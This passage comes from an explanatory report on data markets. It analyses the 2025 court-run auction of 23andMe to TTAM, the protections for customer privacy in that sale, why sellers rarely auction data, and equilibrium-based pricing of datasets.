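TTAM, a non-profit that 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, created to buy the company, argued that the auction had closed too early. According to The Washington Post's *23andMe gets bid from former CEO upending sale to drugmaker Regeneron* (2025), 23andMe told the court that it risked a lawsuit unless it considered further offers. pharmaphorum's *Former CEO wins bidding war for 23andMe, beating Regeneron* reports that TTAM also complained that it had been barred from offering more than $250 million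 because of doubts about its finances. That limit would have stopped TTAM from beating Regeneron, but it doesn't explain why TTAM's backup bid was only $146 million.

The judge, Brian Walsh, questioned 23andMe's first proposal for a new round, which included a limit on bidding and a $10 million breakup fee. Under the revised rules (Fortune, 2025), TTAM would start at $305 million, and Regeneron could counter with at least $315 million. TTAM could then make one final bid, after which Regeneron would have the last chance to bid. Regeneron never countered, and it reportedly cited its assessment of 23andMe's remaining value (*Wall Street Journal*, cited in CNN, 2025).

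#### What protected the customers

About 1.9 million customers deleted their accounts during the bankruptcy, so the database shrank while it was on sale. More than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, mainly because of privacy. Many later dropped their objections, but California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah did not.

TTAM agreed to keep 23andMe's privacy policy, including customers' rights to delete their data and withdraw from research at any time. It also promised not to share personal information with insurers, accepted limits on reselling the data, and offered customers two years of identity-theft monitoring. It planned to set up an independent privacy board within 90 days of the sale.

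A court-appointed ombudsman, the law professor Neil Richards, wanted the company to get each customer's express consent before transferring their data. As a weaker alternative, he suggested letting the buyer hold the data but not use it until customers agreed. His weakest option was to notify customers and remind them that they could delete their data. The deal Walsh approved on June 27 came closest to this last option.

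The legal form of the sale also mattered. 23andMe would move the data to a new subsidiary and sell that subsidiary to TTAM, so the same employees would keep access and nobody new would see the data. OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025) quotes Walsh calling this a sale of customer data "only in a technical sense". California appealed, but a district judge found that the state had failed to show a violation of its genetic-privacy law and noted that customers could still delete their data, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Sale to Proceed as California Continues Appeal*.

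#### How it measures up

The auction was not truthful, because in the final round TTAM could bid only once more and would pay its own bid if it won. In an open auction that raises the price in small steps, bidders do best to stay in until the price reaches their value. Suppose TTAM had valued the company at $400 million and Regeneron had valued it at $340 million. TTAM would have gained $55 million by winning with a final bid of $345 million, but nothing by winning with a bid of $400 million.

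Reopening the bidding brought in an extra $49 million, but it may encourage future bidders to hold back, because they have less reason to make their best offer the first time if they expect a second chance. TTAM's backup bid had been less than half of what it offered soon afterwards.

The sale was individually rational for the bidders, who could stop bidding at any time. Customers did not bid, and the terms in the court's opinion included no payment to them for their data. They could avoid the transfer by deleting their accounts, but would then lose a service they had paid for, and anyone who missed the notices had their data transferred by default. Budget balance was easy to achieve because the buyer's payment went to the seller and no third party had to cover a deficit.

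The sale may not have maximised welfare, because the bids did not account for customers' loss of privacy. The winning price was about $23 per customer. If TTAM valued the company at exactly its bid, and the average customer's loss of privacy was worth more than $23, the sale reduced welfare. A loss that large seems unlikely for most customers, because the same staff would hold the data under the same policy.

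Customers might have worried more about a transfer to a drug company like Regeneron than about one to TTAM. If that extra worry were equivalent to a loss of $5 per customer, or $65 million in total, TTAM would have been the better buyer unless Regeneron valued the company at more than $370 million. The sale rules left some room for such concerns. According to the court's *Order (I) Approving (A) the Debtors' Entry into the Sale Transaction Documents* (2025), 23andMe had to choose the "highest or otherwise best" offer, and a group of states consented partly because Wojcicki had run the company before.

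The auction also treated the database as a rival good, because only one bidder could own the company. Both TTAM and Regeneron could have used copies for research, but each additional copy would have increased the risk to customers.

### Why auctions seem to be rare

Liu and colleagues offer an explanation for why data sellers prefer subscriptions, which may also help explain why they don't hold auctions. Suppose a list of sales contacts is worth 10 a year to a firm if no competitor has it, and 4 a year to each of two competitors if both do. A seller who has already sold the list outright to one firm loses nothing by selling it to the other. The first firm expects this, so it will pay only what a shared list is worth. With a yearly subscription, selling to the second firm brings in 4 but reduces what the first will pay at renewal from 10 to 4, so the seller has a reason to keep the list exclusive.

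A contract could forbid the second sale, but Liu and colleagues argue that the ban would be hard to enforce because the seller could rename the dataset, combine its columns or add a little noise. The same problem would affect an auction of a single copy, since bidders would doubt that it was the only one.

This explanation has the most evidence, though the evidence is indirect. The model predicts that sellers short of cash will prefer one-off sales, which bring in money sooner. On Datarade, going from one round of venture funding to two was associated with a 6.5-percentage-point drop in the likelihood of offering a one-off purchase and a 3.7-point rise in the likelihood of offering a licence. Older companies were also more likely to offer licences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations do not establish causes. Better-funded companies may update their data more often, which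 would also favour subscriptions. The comparison also covers only posted offers, so it doesn't test why sellers avoid auctions.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas emphasise a version of Arrow's paradox, in which a buyer who inspects data can also copy it. This makes data hard to sell by any method, not just by auction. Auction bidders can work from a summary or sample, as in MAPP, the design that uses an auction to set a later posted price. AI developers may even know more about the data than the seller. *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) argues that developers can measure the quality of training data through experiments, while its owners have only a rough idea of it. Uncertainty about quality may well lower bids, but there is little evidence that it stops sellers from holding auctions.

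Restrictions on use are common, and Liu and colleagues note that most data contracts forbid resale. A seller could attach the same ban to every bid, which would also prevent the winner from becoming a competitor. Restrictions cause more trouble when each bidder wants different terms. An offer of $240 million for a three-year licence is hard to rank against one of $250 million, partly in credits, for five years. Such differences are easier to handle in a negotiation, but the 23andMe sale shows that an auction can handle them too if someone has the authority to judge which offer is best.

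A lack of competing bidders would also make auctions pointless. A second-price auction with one bidder and no minimum price earns nothing, and with a minimum price it amounts to a posted price. Based on 78 deals, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe the market for AI training data as relatively concentrated. But completed deals don't show how many other companies wanted the same data. 23andMe attracted seven bidders, so large and unusual datasets can draw competition.

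A simpler reason follows from Myerson's theory. If a seller knows roughly what buyers will pay, can make unlimited copies and faces buyers who don't compete with one another, a posted price earns as much as the best auction. An auction becomes useful when the seller doesn't know demand or is selling something that only one buyer can have. Only one buyer could take control of 23andMe, for example, whereas a contact list can be copied for many buyers. This explanation fits the evidence from Datarade, but nobody seems to have tested it directly against the others.

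### Prices that clear the market without bids

A platform could also calculate prices instead of collecting bids. *Data Pricing via Competitive Equilibrium* (Bhaskar Ray Chaudhury and three colleagues, 2026) proposes this, and *Towards Equilibrium Theory in Data Markets* (Ray Chaudhury, 2025) explains the method.

In the basic model, buyers have fixed budgets and spend them on the data that is most useful to them for the money. They can buy part of a dataset at a proportional price. Ray Chaudhury adapts the usual market-clearing condition to data by replacing the sum of the buyers' demands with the maximum, so for each dataset, the buyer who wants the most must want exactly all of it.

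Suppose one dataset is on sale and three buyers have budgets of 10, 8 and 3. The clearing price is 10, so the first buyer gets all of the dataset, the second gets 80% and the third gets 30%. If the item were a plot of land, the clearing price would be 21, and the buyers would divide the plot in proportion to their budgets. The seller earns 21 in both cases, but each buyer gets a larger share of the dataset than they would of the land.

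Ray Chaudhury reports that such prices always exist in this model and are unique. A computer can find approximate prices quickly with a procedure that resembles an auction, although the buyers don't bid in it. It is still unknown whether the exact prices can be found quickly.

The method has weaknesses as a substitute for an auction. It withholds part of the dataset from two of the buyers, although giving them full copies would cost nothing. It also requires the platform to know buyers' budgets and values, and a buyer can gain by misreporting its budget. If the first buyer claimed a budget of 8, the price would fall to 8, and that buyer would get the whole dataset and keep 2.

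Revenue can also be very low when buyers care about keeping their money. *Revenue-Optimal Pricing for Budget-Constrained Buyers in Data Markets* gives an example in which one buyer has a budget of 2 and the others have 1.9. The clearing price is 2, because at any lower price the buyer with the larger budget would want more than one whole dataset. With a hundred buyers, the seller therefore earns 2 instead of about 190.

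Competing sellers may not stick to the clearing prices either. In Ray Chaudhury's example, a hundred buyers with budgets of 3 value one dataset five times as highly as another, and one more buyer, with a budget of 10, wants only the first dataset. The clearing prices are 10 and 2, at which the first seller earns 110 and the second earns 200. If the first seller cuts its price to 9, the hundred buyers spend all their money on its dataset. The first seller then earns 309, and the second earns nothing.

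More flexible pricing may help. *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets* describes a market where sellers can divide a dataset into parts and charge different rates for each. It proves that there are always prices at which no seller could more than double its revenue by switching to a single rate. In simulations with up to 20 buyers and 25 sellers of news data, prices settled within 137 rounds, after which no seller could gain by switching to a single rate.

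In *How to Price Data*, Kulkarni, Shahkar and Mehta (2026) look for stable prices, which no seller would want to change, rather than prices that clear the market. They study markets where all buyers have the same use for the data but different budgets. If buyers need several datasets in fixed proportions, as when vaccine developers need patient records from every region, stable prices always exist. A platform can quickly find those that are best for both buyers and sellers, but sellers who adjust their own prices may settle on worse ones. If datasets can replace one another, stable prices may not exist even with two sellers, unless the platform charges each buyer a different price.
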